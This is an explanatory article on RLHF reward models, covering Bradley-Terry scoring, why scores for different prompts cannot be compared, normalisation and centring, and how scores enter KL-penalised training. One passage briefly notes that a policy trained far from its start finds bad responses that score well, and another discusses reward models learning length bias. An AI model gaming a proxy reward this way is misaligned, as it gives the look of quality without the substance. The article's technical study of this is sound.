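# Reward model scores in language model alignment: comparing them across prompts, normalising them, and using written feedback instead

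## What is a reward model, and why does it give a single number?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number, which estimates how good a person would find the answer. Chatbot developers need this estimate because training requires far more judgements than people can make by hand. The best-known method that uses a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

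The prompt is the input to a language model, and the response is the text it returns. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The term fits because the model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and training shifts those probabilities. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which is preferred.

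### From a preference pair to a score

The model card (documentation page) for two reward models from the developer Skywork gives an example prompt with two responses. In the prompt, Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits her apples equally among herself and her 2 siblings. One response divides 9 apples by 3 people and answers 3. The other leaves Jane out, divides by 2 to get 4.5, and answers 4.

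An annotator who compares the two would mark the answer "3" as better. The label doesn't record why it is better or by how much. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes that the usual practice is to discard this and keep only which response was preferred. Meta used preference strength in Llama 2, training for a wider gap in score when the preference was clearer, and dropped it in Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale. Annotators can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, they ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

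A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers (a vector). A final layer normally turns this vector into probabilities for the next word, but the developer replaces that layer with one that has a single output. *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes this output as r = W · h, where h is the vector at the last token of the response and W is a list of learned weights. The formula doesn't bound r, so it can be 0.3 or −40.

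Training then needs a rule that connects two scores to one label. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

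loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 1 point higher, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong label. This push shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, because a wider gap always lowers the loss.

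The model card for NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gives scores for two answers to the question of what 1+1 is. "1+1=2" scores −3.28 and "1+1=3" scores −4.28, a gap of exactly 1. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that gap means only 73% confidence that the correct answer is better, even though no annotator would get this wrong. This reading is only approximate, since NVIDIA trained the model on a mixture of comparisons and ratings, but the example is a good reason not to take the probabilities at face value.

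### Why the signal is one number

A training algorithm changes the policy in small steps, and at each step it has to determine whether a change is an improvement. Making one response more likely makes others less likely, so the algorithm needs to account for how much better one response is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose one policy always gives a middling response, while a second gives a good response half the time and a bad one the other half. If the good, middling and bad responses score 2, 0 and −1, the second policy averages 0.5 and is better than the first, which averages 0. If they score 2, 0 and −3, the ranking is the same, but the second policy averages −0.5 and is worse than the first.

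Separate scores for accuracy and clarity would not be enough to rank an accurate but muddled response against a clear but slightly wrong one. Somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts. Most reward models make such trade-offs without showing them, but the ArmoRM model card, by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, shows how that model makes them. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, such as truthfulness or verbosity, computes a weight for each from the prompt, and adds the weighted ratings into one score. In the card's demonstration, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the largest weight falls on code complexity, which has no obvious connection to synonyms.

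Lambert defended the single score in an essay, Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, mainly by comparing it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. He argued that DPO pushes every response fully into a good or bad category, whereas a score has gradations that help reinforcement learning. He gave no experimental evidence for this. To show how opaque the number can be, he fed a publicly available reward model a sentence that grew word by word. "I love to walk" scored −0.39, "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31, and adding a comma and the word "what" brought the score down to −0.20. Fragments are an unfair test because reward models normally train on complete responses, but nothing in the output explains why the score changed so much.

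### Where the score comes from

Many reward models learn from comparisons, as in the apples example. Skywork trained both of its models on about 80,000 preference pairs. When a model is trained this way, only the differences between its scores are meaningful.

Other reward models learn to predict ratings that annotators give to each response by itself, often on a five-point scale. Their scores are therefore on the annotators' scale and can be compared with the annotators' ratings. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people rated a response 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the model predicted 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. For mathematics and code, the rating can simply be correct or incorrect. Lambert calls models trained on such labels outcome reward models, and they output the probability that the answer is right.

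The third source is an LLM judge, a language model that receives its grading instructions in words and may need no special training. It can be told to pick the better of two responses or to give a grade, though how consistently judges use a grading scale is a separate problem. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers ignore the written verdict and use the probability of the verdict word as the score. NVIDIA (2025) built a hybrid along these lines. The user names a principle, such as correctness, and the model is asked whether the response satisfies it. The score is the model's raw output for "Yes" minus its raw output for "No", so a score of 4.875 means that "Yes" is about 130 times as probable as "No".

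Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models in evaluations. In *RewardBench* (2024), which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the best freely available judge scored 75.4 and the best trained classifier scored 89.0. But by October 2024, a judge had scored 93.5 on the leaderboard that Skywork reproduces, less than a point behind the leader.

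### What the score is for

In reinforcement learning, the score enters an objective that the policy should make as large as possible:

average score of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second part is the KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become since training began. If a typical response has become ten times as probable, the divergence is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 points from the score. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point will find bad responses that score well.

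The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: multiply the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A gap of 1 point between two responses thus multiplies the odds between them by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. So the size of the scores matters here, but only relative to β. Anyone who doubles all scores must also double β to get the same policy. (The writer of a reply in *Reward Model reward value range*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes the point about the ratio but then advises dividing β where the algebra calls for multiplying.)

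NVIDIA used its 2024 reward model this way, with a basic reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE, and reports that the resulting chatbot led three automatic benchmarks at the time. In another model card for the same reward model, *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, NVIDIA also lists filtering and ranking responses as uses, and recommends the unrounded scores for both.

The simplest form of ranking is best-of-n, which samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 100 to all of them would not change which response is kept.

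Scores can also be used to build new preference pairs without annotators. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open family of language models, the developers collected responses from models of widely varying ability, had a judge score them from 1 to 5, and paired the highest with the lowest for each prompt. This produced 245,898 pairs with an average gap of 3.77 points out of a possible 4. The gap is wide because the method deliberately picks the extremes, so it doesn't measure how well the judge separates responses of similar quality.

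Filtering can compare reward model scores within a prompt or across prompts. Skywork trained a preliminary reward model, scored an existing set of safety pairs with it and kept only the pairs in which the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one, so each comparison was within a single prompt. For another part of its data, Skywork compared responses to many different prompts, keeping the samples with the highest ArmoRM scores in mathematics, in code and in everything else. It first subtracted 0.1 from the scores of one subset and 0.05 from those of another to favour the remaining sources, and shifts that small can only affect the selection if the scores lie close together.

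The most demanding use is accepting or rejecting a response against a threshold. Best-of-n returns a response even when all n are bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses this by letting labellers also reject every candidate. The reward model then learns a rejection threshold for each prompt along with the scores, and the reported score is how far a response falls above or below that threshold. A score of zero means the response is just good enough, a reference point that a model trained only on comparisons cannot provide.

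### Raw scores from released models

The scores that released models actually produce share neither a zero nor a range. The table collects the demonstrations from the model cards.

| Reward model | Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Jane's apples | 0.56 | −8.50 | 9.06 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | Jane's apples | 13.69 | −9.19 | 22.88 |
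| NVIDIA, 2024 | 1+1 | −3.28 | −4.28 | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA, 2025 (principle: correctness) | 1+1 | 4.88 | −4.88 | 9.75 |

The two Skywork models were trained on the same collection of pairs and scored the same two responses, yet one gives the correct answer 0.56 and the other gives it 13.69. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the larger model's scores imply that the wrong answer has about one chance in 8,600 of being preferred, and the smaller model's scores imply about one in nine billion. No group of annotators is that reliable. NVIDIA's 2024 model gives even the correct sum a negative score, so a negative score does not mean that an answer is wrong. ArmoRM's score is described as lying between 0 and 1, so it could not be compared directly with the scores in the table.

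These are single demonstrations, but *RewardBench* found the same variety across a whole test set. Few of the models it examined had bell-shaped score distributions, and fewer still had scores centred on zero. These differences don't affect a model's place on the leaderboard, because the benchmark checks only which of two responses scores higher. Skywork's two models reach 94.3 and 93.1 on the leaderboard, despite their different score ranges.

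Even with a single reward model, a higher score means a better response only when both responses answer the same prompt, as NVIDIA warns on its 2024 model card. The scores for each prompt may include a constant, called the prompt offset, that differs from one prompt to the next and that comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal.

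## Why can scores for different prompts not be compared?

Annotators compare responses to the same prompt. They are not asked whether an explanation of why the sky is blue is better than a limerick about a lighthouse, so preference pairs contain no information about which should score higher. A reward model still scores both, but the scores are not comparable just because they come from the same network.

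### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define a second reward model:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the gap under the second model is

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The constant cancels in the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Since the training loss depends only on this gap, r and r′ have the same loss on every training pair and every held-out pair. c can be any function of the prompt, such as one that adds 100 if the prompt begins with a vowel. Zhao (2026) gives this proof in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, and concludes that the zero of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Asking annotators to rank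 many responses at once doesn't remove this freedom. *A-IPO* (2025), which describes a training method whose reward also depends on the user's intent, notes the same freedom for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings.

The Bradley-Terry model had a milder version of this problem in its older use, ranking players in a league. Adding the same constant to every player's score leaves the predicted win probabilities unchanged, so one extra condition is needed to fix the scores. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires them to sum to zero. One such condition is enough when the matches link every player to every other, directly or through shared opponents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a public ranking of chatbots with 130 models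 and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

In preference data, by contrast, each response typically takes part in one comparison, as Sun and colleagues point out, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. In league terms, each comparison is a match between two players who never meet anyone else. The labels leave one constant undetermined for each match, so a dataset of 80,000 pairs has 80,000 undetermined constants.

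### Two prompts with three responses each

The table shows scores from two imaginary reward models. Annotators compared all three explanations of the blue sky with each other, then did the same for all three limericks. In both cases they preferred A to B and B to C.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, A | 2 | 2 |
| Sky, B | 1 | 1 |
| Sky, C | −1 | −1 |
| Limerick, A | 0 | 4 |
| Limerick, B | −1 | 3 |
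| Limerick, C | −4 | 0 |

In both models, the scores for the explanations differ by 1, 2 and 3 points, and those for the limericks by 1, 3 and 4 points. Both models therefore give the six labels the same probabilities (73%, 88%, 95%, 73%, 95% and 98%) and have the same average loss, 0.145. No test that compares only responses to the same prompt can distinguish the two models on these responses.

Yet their scores lead to opposite conclusions about which prompt got the better response. Model 1 scores the two best explanations above every limerick, while Model 2 scores the two best limericks above every explanation. The only difference is that Model 2 adds 4 to every limerick's score. Annotators who only compare limericks with limericks would give the same labels whether all three were dreadful or delightful, however many labels they gave.

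### How the network ends up with an offset

The labels leave the offset open, but a network has to output some number. What decides it?

A label pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down equally, so it does not directly move their midpoint. The midpoint moves during training only because the model scores all responses with the same weights, so an update for one pair also changes the scores of many others.

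Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, describe a separate Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, then replace these models with one shared network. The level of each prompt's scores is a by-product of that sharing. For example, if comparisons on mathematics prompts train the network to reward worked steps, three responses to a cooking question may all score higher because they contain worked steps, even though no annotator compared them with responses to any other prompt.

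So the offset can carry some information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, checked this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Across prompts, the correlation between a model's mean score and the mean human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Evidently, the mean scores roughly track human ratings only when the models are given the original prompt.

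However, some of the models in that test had learned from ratings, which constrain the level. If people rate a response 3 and the model predicts 13, the squared error is 100, however well the model orders the responses. Adding c(x) therefore changes the loss of a model trained on ratings, and training pulls its average score for each prompt towards the average human rating, which training on comparisons does not do. Not all of the variation in level is informative, though. On a related dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts still accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the scores of six models.

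Developers can add a condition to the training loss to fix the offset, but it has to apply to each prompt separately. Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero. They introduced it to restrain extreme scores, and it also sets the model's overall average score. But if one prompt in the batch has an offset of +5 and another has −5, the two cancel in the sum and the penalty corrects neither.

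### Equal gaps can mean unequal differences in quality

Even if we knew every prompt's offset and removed it, a gap of 1 point could still mean different things for different prompts, because of what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators.

Sun and colleagues state the assumptions explicitly. Each response has a fixed true quality. An annotator perceives that quality plus a personal bias, and prefers the response with the higher perceived quality. The difference between the biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution (bell-shaped, with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution) whose width is the same for all prompts and responses. The probability of preferring one response to the other is then exactly the logistic function of the difference in their true quality.

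The constant width is hard to believe. Annotators mostly agree on arithmetic and often disagree about poems. If the width is s(x) for prompt x, the rule becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((q₁ − q₂) / s(x))

where q₁ and q₂ are the true qualities. A standard reward model fits σ(r₁ − r₂) to the same labels, so the gap that it learns is (q₁ − q₂) / s(x), the difference in quality divided by the amount of disagreement. Suppose two responses differ in quality by 2 units. On an arithmetic prompt with s = 0.5, the learned gap is 4 points, and 98% of annotators prefer the better response. On a poetry prompt with s = 2, the learned gap is 1 point, and 73% do. The difference in quality is the same, but one gap is four times the other.

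In *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) compares this to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. He suggests adding a second output to the network that estimates how hard each response is to evaluate, then dividing the score gap by that estimate during training. These are preliminary notes, and he does not test the idea. I expect it to help less than it seems to, because doubling both the scores and the estimated difficulty for one prompt leaves the formula unchanged, so comparisons alone can't separate score from difficulty.

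Prompts also differ in how much their responses vary. Nearly all responses to "What is 1+1?" are the same, whereas responses to a request for a business plan can range from useless to excellent. Scoring 1 point above the average response is therefore remarkable for the first prompt and ordinary for the second. A wide spread of scores can come from either large differences in quality or small differences on which all annotators agree.

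Prompts also differ in difficulty, which creates a problem that changing the units of the scores cannot solve. A partly correct proof of a hard theorem is worse than a perfect answer to 1+1 if responses are judged on correctness, but it might be better if each response is judged against what a competent expert could have written. Annotators don't have to choose between these standards when they compare two responses to the same prompt. Comparing responses to different prompts requires that choice, and preference labels don't show which standard to use.

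### The part of the score that ignores the prompt

The offset depends on the prompt but not on the response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead studied a part of the score that depends only on the response.

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, on preference pairs from two datasets on which it had been trained. For each pair, they computed the gap between the two responses' scores with the original prompt, then replaced the prompt with others from the same dataset and computed the gap again. The new gaps were still centred on the original values, even though the responses had been written for a different prompt. They attribute this to the sparseness of the data. Almost every pair contains responses that occur nowhere else, so a network can reduce the loss by learning which response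 looks better without using the prompt.

A reward model can be right to keep the same preference when the prompt changes. "1+1=3" is false under any prompt, so the model should probably still prefer "1+1=2" when the question is about Roman history. Keeping the preference is a problem when the prompt should reverse it, for example by asking for the shortest possible answer.

To measure the effect, they split the score into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

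r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

Averaging a response's score over many prompts can fail to isolate the prompt-free part of the score. In one example, the first of two responses scores 1,000,000 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while the second scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second about 1, even though the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

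Their own definition uses preferences. For each pair of responses, they find the number g that makes the average of σ(gap − g) over prompts equal ½. Prompts that are more likely to produce the two responses get more weight in this average. After subtracting g, neither response is preferred when the prompt is unknown, so g is the prompt-free gap. In the example, g is about −1, which correctly favours the second response. The average always falls as g rises, so a binary search can find g without an extra model.

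They then used g to choose training pairs. At each step, the method trains on the pairs in a batch that have small prompt-free gaps and puts the rest back for possible use later. In a first experiment, they built a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one 80% of the time. A small reward model with ordinary training quickly learned to favour length and averaged 50.6 on RewardBench. With the selection method, it averaged 55.8.

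A second experiment added pairs in which an extra instruction reversed the label. If annotators had preferred the longer response, the new prompt asked for one as short as possible, so the shorter response became the preferred one. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4, compared with 52.0 for training on the original pairs alone. The selection brought the score back up to 51.6.

The gains also appeared on ordinary data. With 300,000 pairs from a public collection, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral with 7 billion. RRM, an earlier method for the same problem, reached 77% and 70% respectively.

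These results are good, but they provide little evidence on whether scores can be compared across prompts, because the offsets could have grown or shrunk without affecting RewardBench results. They are indirectly relevant, since a reward model that favours length regardless of the prompt will tend to give higher scores to all responses to prompts that call for long answers. Mao and colleagues also warn against using the prompt-related part as a score in its own right, because the two parts may not simply add up.

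### Which uses of a score survive

Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. The table distinguishes between adding a constant to all the scores for a single prompt and stretching them, which means multiplying them all by a positive number.

| Use | Does an added constant matter? | Does stretching matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on preference pairs | No | No |
| Best-of-n | No | No |
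| Keeping pairs with a large gap | No | Yes |
| Best policy under the KL penalty | No | Yes |
| Training on sampled responses | Only as noise | Yes |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | No | Yes |
| Accepting responses above a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled selection | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing averages over different prompts | Yes | Yes |

Pairwise accuracy and best-of-n depend only on the order of the scores, which neither change affects. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to identify good ones. That is true for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

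### Why the offset drops out of reinforcement learning

Zhao derives the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty as follows. Fix a prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the starting model. The objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

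r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Adding a constant c to every score for this prompt multiplies the numerator and every term of Z by e^(c/β). The two factors cancel, so π* stays the same. With β = 0.1, the 4 points that Model 2 adds to each limerick's score multiply both the numerator and Z by e⁴⁰, so the probability of each limerick doesn't change.

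A real policy uses the same weights for all prompts and never quite reaches this optimum, but the conclusion still holds. Adding c(x) to the scores raises the objective by the average of c(x) over the training prompts. The policy does not affect which prompts it receives, so no update can change this average.

DPO relies on the same cancellation. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

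The last term is infeasible to compute because Z is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Some people use β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as a score. This score is zero when the response's probability has not changed since training began, which is a definite reference point but not a measure of whether the response is good.

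Stretching the scores for one prompt does not cancel out. Doubling them, for example, has the same effect as halving β for that prompt alone. In the earlier example, two responses with the same difference in quality had a gap of 4 points on the arithmetic prompt and 1 point on the poetry prompt. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response by about 55 in arithmetic and by 2.7 in poetry. This is a side effect of the labelling model, and I doubt that many developers choose it deliberately, though one can defend it because it makes training change the model less where annotators disagree.

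### How a harmless constant can still slow training down

Training has to estimate the direction of improvement from a limited number of sampled responses. In REINFORCE, each sample contributes its score multiplied by ∇log π(y), the direction in which the policy's weights must move to make that response more likely. (The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, a list of derivatives with respect to all the weights.) Adding c to the scores adds this to the average contribution:

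c Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = c Σ ∇π(y) = c ∇ Σ π(y) = c ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. On average, the constant contributes nothing.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make individual samples much noisier. For example, suppose a policy with a single adjustable weight gives two responses a probability of ½ each, and ∇log π is +½ for the first and −½ for the second. Each sample contributes its score times ∇log π, so scores of 1 and 0 give contributions of 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Adding 10 to both scores changes the contributions to 5.5 and −5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 5.25. Estimating the direction equally well then takes 441 times as many samples, and an update based on one sample goes the wrong way half the time.

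Subtracting ½ instead, the average of the two original scores, makes both contributions 0.25 and removes the noise. This is why practical algorithms subtract a baseline and train on the difference, called the advantage. A baseline that matches each prompt's typical score removes the offset, but a single baseline for all prompts leaves the differences between their offsets as noise.

### Uses that need comparable scores

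Using a single threshold assumes that the same score is good enough for every prompt. In the limerick example, a threshold of 1.5 accepts one response under Model 1 and three under Model 2, although the two models fit the labels equally well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested thresholds on six real reward models, setting each threshold to keep 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but 46 to 60 percent of the responses in HelpSteer2, a later dataset from the same series. The later responses come from different models and may be better, so offsets may not fully explain the difference. Still, a threshold meant to discard 70 percent of the new data would have discarded only about half of it.

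Pooled selection has the same weakness. Keeping the three highest-scoring of the six responses in the example leaves two explanations and one limerick under Model 1, but two limericks and one explanation under Model 2. When the pool contains thousands of prompts, the offsets affect which kinds of prompt remain in the data, so a filter meant to remove bad responses can remove all the prompts on a subject.

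The average scores of two policies can be compared only when both answer the same prompts, because each offset then enters both averages equally and cancels from the difference. If the prompts differ, the offsets don't cancel. In the example, the explanations average 0.67 under both models, while the limericks average −1.67 under Model 1 and 2.33 under Model 2. The average score can therefore rise during training merely because the mix of prompts has shifted towards those with high offsets.

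Stretching can distort a comparison between two policies even when both answer the same prompts. Suppose a new policy gains 4 points on one arithmetic prompt and loses 1 point on each of three poetry prompts. Its average rises by 0.25, so it looks better than the old policy. But if a point on a poetry prompt represents four times as much quality as a point on an arithmetic prompt, as in the earlier example, the new policy has gained 2 units of quality and lost 6.

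## What does putting scores on a scale from −1 to +1 or 0 to 10 achieve?

Raw scores such as −3.28 for a correct sum are hard to interpret, so developers often convert them to a familiar scale. The simplest conversions apply one formula to every score, whatever the prompt. Suppose a reward model scores three explanations of why the sky is blue at 12, 6 and 4, and three limericks at 1, −1 and −8. The table shows what the common formulas do to these six scores.

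| Method | Sky, A | Sky, B | Sky, C | Limerick, A | Limerick, B | Limerick, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −8 |
| Min-max, 0 to 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Min-max, −1 to +1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Standardising | 1.56 | 0.59 | 0.27 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −1.67 |
| Clipping at ±5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| tanh | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.762 | −0.762 | −1.000 |
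| Logistic function | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000 |

Min-max rescaling moves the lowest score to the bottom of the new range and the highest to the top, and spaces the others in proportion. Standardising subtracts the mean score (2.33 here) and divides by the standard deviation (6.18), so the results have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with that limit. Tanh is S-shaped like the logistic function, but its outputs lie between −1 and +1.

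### The pooled order stays the same

For every formula in the table except clipping, a higher score always gives a higher result, so the six responses stay in the same order. Clipping can create ties, as it does between the two best explanations, but it never reverses the order of two responses.

Suppose that 8 points of each explanation's score are a prompt offset that has nothing to do with quality. Without it, the explanations would score 4, −2 and −4, and the best limerick would beat two of them. No row of the table puts that limerick above any explanation. A more elaborate formula would not help if the score is its only input, because it would have to give the same result to every response that scores 4, even if 4 is excellent on one prompt and terrible on another.

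Rescaling doesn't improve thresholds either, because accepting everything above 5 on the 0 to 10 scale accepts exactly the responses with more than 2 raw points. A 7 on this scale only means that the response lies 70% of the way from the worst score in the collection to the best, although it looks like a grade. Adding a response with a raw score of −28 would change the 7 to 8.5.

Squashing can also erase part of the ranking when a computer rounds the results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language model training, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. The tanh values of 12, 6 and 4 all round to exactly 1, so the three explanations get the same score.

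### A narrower range strengthens the KL penalty

Min-max rescaling and standardising are both linear, meaning they multiply every score by a number a and then add a number b. The gap between any two scores is therefore multiplied by a and unaffected by b.

Mapping scores from a range of −8 to 12 onto 0 to 10 halves every gap between them. Since the best policy depends only on the ratio of the gaps to β, training on the new scores with the same β acts like training on the old scores with 2β. For the explanations with 6 and 4 points and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better one by 7.4 with the raw scores and by 2.7 with the rescaled scores. Mapping to −1 to +1 divides every gap by 10, so the same β acts like 10β.

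After rescaling, the gaps also no longer give preference probabilities directly. A raw gap of 2 means an 88% chance that an annotator prefers the better explanation. The same gap becomes 1 on the 0 to 10 scale, which the logistic function turns into 73%, and 0.2 on the −1 to +1 scale, which it turns into 55%. Recovering the original 88% requires the conversion factor.

Rescaling can also make the probabilities more accurate. A reply in the forum thread *Reward Model reward value range* recommends fitting a single number T, the temperature, on preference pairs outside the reward model's training data, so that σ(gap / T) predicts the labels as well as possible. The developer then divides all scores by T. For example, Skywork's smaller model scored the right answer about Jane's apples 22.88 points above the wrong one. If annotators picked the wrong answer in such pairs once in 100 times, a gap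 of 4.6 would fit, and T would be about 5. But a single temperature corrects only the average overconfidence, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident about poems and underconfident about arithmetic.

The conversion factor can also drift during training if the developer keeps recalculating it. With min-max rescaling, a single response that scores 32 widens the range in the example from 20 points to 40, which halves every gap between rescaled scores and doubles the effective β. The same forum reply advises against recomputing the minimum and maximum for each batch and prefers standardising. That is reasonable because one outlier usually changes the standard deviation less than the range, but a running standard deviation also drifts.

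### Choosing a zero for the whole model

Early RLHF projects set the zero point by adding a single constant to every score. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries in its dataset averaged 0. Ouyang et al. (2022) did the same for InstructGPT, using responses written by their labellers. The shift doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the scores easier to read, because a positive score now means "better than the average human-written response". This holds only across the whole dataset, since on a prompt with a high offset even a poor response can score above zero.

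Other developers add a penalty during training to centre the reward model's scores on zero. *BaseReward*, a recipe for reward models that judge images as well as text, tested one such penalty, the average of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² over the preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and this penalty depends only on their sum, so a sufficiently flexible network can keep every gap and still move the midpoint of every pair to zero. The explanations that scored 6 and 4 would then score 1 and −1, the same as the limericks.

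Centring removes the offset, but only by assuming that every pair is equally good on average. If annotators had compared the explanations with 12 and 4 points, the second would get −4 instead of −1. *BaseReward* (2025) varied the weight of the centring penalty from 0 to 0.1 and left it out of the default recipe. The forum reply, by contrast, recommends a weight of about 0.01 and claims that the penalty removes the ambiguity of the offset.

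The penalty that Hong and colleagues proposed, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, is weaker because it constrains only the average over a whole batch:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (mean of all scores in the batch)²

They added it to reduce overfitting. A score is the product of the length of the weight vector W, the length of the vector h that represents the text, and the cosine of the angle between them. They found that W keeps a length of about 1 during training, so the network widens the gaps between scores mainly through h. The lengths of h then become increasingly uneven, and they vary even more on unfamiliar text.

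The penalty in Hong and colleagues' formula is the square of the batch's mean score. Its derivative is the same for every response, so it pushes all scores up or down together, and scores of +20 and −20 cancel, leaving no push. They write that the penalty restrains each response in proportion to its own score, which would pull outliers in, but the derivative they give belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. Their experiments may still show a real benefit, but their explanation for it is incomplete.

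In one experiment, reward models were trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark of such pairs that includes hard cases where the two responses differ subtly.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
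| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

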